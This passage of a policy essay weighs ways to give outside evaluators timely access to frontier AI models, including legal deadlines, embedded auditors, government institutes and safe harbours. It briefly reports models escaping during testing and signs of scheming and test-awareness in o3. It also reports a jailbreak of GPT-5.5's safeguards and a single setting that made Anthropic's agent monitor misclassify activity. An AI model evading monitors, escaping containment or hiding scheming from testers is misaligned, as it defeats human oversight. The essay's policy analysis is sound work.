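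The deadline could run from the day the developer first lets staff use the model for their work. OpenAI's safety overview mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so at least one developer already has a dated event that a law could refer to. But the developer decides when that event happens, and could describe a model as still in testing while hundreds of engineers write code with it. It is safer to define the date by what the model does, such as the first day it does any work other than its own tests.

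From that day, the developer could have the usual five working days to give evaluators access, with a daily penalty for delay. Making staff wait until the 20 days of testing are over would be more protective, but it would delay the company's research, including safety research, by about five weeks for every new model.

A deadline counted from the start of internal use would still have been too late for Hugging Face, because the models escaped during testing. Some warning signs also appear only during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also warn that signs of scheming can appear partway through training but no longer be visible in the finished model.

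They therefore recommend continuous assessment by evaluators who work inside the company, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would need samples of the training environments and versions of the model saved during training. Their work needn't delay anything, because it can run alongside training. A quarterly schedule would also fit California's SB 53, under which developers send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

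Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. A developer that releases a new model every 75 days would release about five between audits. A yearly audit is fine for checking whether a company follows its written procedures, but much too slow for learning how a particular model behaves.

A developer could also avoid any of these deadlines by not telling the authority that a model exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors check how a company uses its computing power, since a large training run is hard to hide in a complete record of that use. But its January 2026 estimate was that auditors could detect undisclosed major training runs in early 2027 at best. Until then, the authority would depend on developers to notify it honestly and on employees to report dishonest notices.

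### Stolen weights and trade secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Every additional organisation with deep access is another target for thieves, and some evaluators are small nonprofits with modest security budgets.

Most tests don't require the developer to hand over the weights. *Expanding External Access* recommends interfaces that let evaluators use some of the deeper methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. An attacker who steals an evaluator's password can misuse the interface, and the probabilities a model assigns to each next word can reveal parts of its design. For the deepest access, it is better for evaluators to work in the developer's offices, as METR staff now do at Anthropic.

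Evaluators on site will overhear things, however, and may later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods like the one-year US ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly. Such restrictions address the worry about trade secrets well, but they are weaker protection against foreign intelligence services, which can target an evaluator without hiring anyone.

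Developers also worry about what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, because findings could reveal trade secrets. An outside report on a failure could also become evidence in a lawsuit, and under a voluntary system only the companies that cooperate run that risk. Charnock and colleagues think this could discourage developers from taking part. This problem is one of the better arguments for a legal duty, since a law would expose careful and careless developers to the same scrutiny.

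### Delayed products, rushed reports and changing versions

Five weeks is a long time in a market where the leading model changes every few months. The actual delay would be shorter, because outsiders can work while developers run their own pre-release tests. A developer that normally tests a nearly finished model for three weeks, for example, would release it two weeks later than usual.

As with drug approvals, a fixed date could lead to rushed conclusions, but these evaluators may report that they don't know whether the model is safe. The bigger danger is probably that the 20-day minimum becomes the norm. A developer could give evaluators exactly 20 days for its most complicated model and claim that this is adequate under the law. The law should let the authority set a longer period in advance for models with unusual new abilities.

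Developers often change a model until the last moment. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI thought some early reviewers had missed late improvements. The UK's AISI had a more serious version of this problem with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI's experts took only six hours to find a jailbreak, a prompting method that defeated OpenAI's safeguards everywhere they tried it. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration.

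Restarting the 20 days after every change would prevent this, but it would punish developers for fixing what the evaluators found. A better rule would give the evaluators the final version, with a list of changes, at least five working days before release. They would repeat the tests the changes are most likely to affect, and only a large difference in the results would restart the 20 days. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests checking statistically whether the model on sale is the one the auditors examined.

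### Who would do the testing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a fragmented field, concentrated in well-resourced places, in which auditors lack shared standards and tools. Charnock and colleagues also think few organisations are qualified to work inside a developer, and that these organisations may have to take staff away from research and testing models before release.

A rough calculation suggests that the staffing and cost are manageable. If five developers each release five models a year, and two teams of five people spend 35 working days on each model, the work would take 8,750 working days a year, or about 40 full-time staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at its lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000. Two audits of each of the 25 models would therefore cost $15 million to $30 million a year, which developers that earn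 billions can easily afford.

Finding 40 people with the right skills is harder, because the developers want the same people and can pay them more. The work would also come in bursts. Anthropic and OpenAI released their September models two days apart, so a system with just enough staff for an average month would have missed its deadlines that month.

New evaluators are entering the field. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Large firms could supply staff quickly, but many also sell AI services, which makes it harder to show that they are independent.

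*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends keeping evaluators independent of developers by never tying fees to findings and by preventing any evaluator from getting too much of its revenue from one client. It also calls for urgent research into alternatives to payment by the audited company. Under a legal deadline, an approved evaluator would no longer need the developer's goodwill to test the next model. The authority could go further by assigning evaluators to models and paying them from a levy on developers.

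These rules would not settle every argument about bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about dangers from AI. Two evaluators from different backgrounds who publish separately would be more convincing than one with no financial conflicts of interest.

### Testing by government institutes

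A government institute's staff can hold security clearances, so they can know things that a private evaluator can't, such as classified details of how foreign states attack computer networks. The institute's budget doesn't come from developers, and it can directly warn the people who would have to act. Developers may also trust it with material they would hesitate to show a nonprofit. A deadline doesn't provide any of this expertise or authority.

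But the institute works for the government, whose priorities may change. Officials at the US testing centre, CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to an Associated Press story on PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The public may also not know the rules. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

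AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 shows that even a respected government tester can end up without access to a model's final version if it has no right to that access. A statutory deadline could therefore help government institutes as well as private evaluators.

### Negotiated access

Evaluators who work with a developer by agreement can examine things that no lawmaker would have thought to list in a statute. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor that activity. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer that resented the evaluation could have handed over everything a statute required without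 helping METR understand any of it.

Agreements can also give researchers access quickly. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, were working inside OpenAI by August at the latest. But they had only six days there and couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

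The developers have since promised more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised employee-like access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for such arrangements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing such a body before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate their testing.

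An industry body could update its tests within weeks, while a legislature might need years. But the body's members could also weaken the rules together, and a developer that refused to join would face no consequences unless customers or governments insisted on membership. OpenAI apparently sees a role for legislation too. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation".

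### Protection for researchers who test without permission

Researchers who probe a model without the developer's consent may lose their accounts or receive legal threats. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites calls for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect researchers who act in good faith.

This is the only approach with no waiting time. Researchers could start investigating their own questions on the day of the release, without an application, an approved employer or a place on a list. It would also do more than any deadline to relieve the shortage of evaluators, because thousands of people could look for faults that 40 professionals had missed. It would cost the developer very little, since these researchers would use the same product as everyone else.

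For the same reason, researchers relying on a safe harbour would see only what a customer sees. They would have no access to a model before its release, to its activations or training, or to anything the company uses internally. A safe harbour could also protect attackers who claim to be doing research only after they are caught. *Frontier AI Auditing* would therefore limit protection to auditors and researchers who follow established good practice, and would keep everyone liable for real damage.

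A legislature could adopt a safe harbour without setting up an authority, approving evaluators or setting a single deadline. It could then protect researchers who test GPT-6.2 Astra's successors while it is still deciding who should see those models before release.
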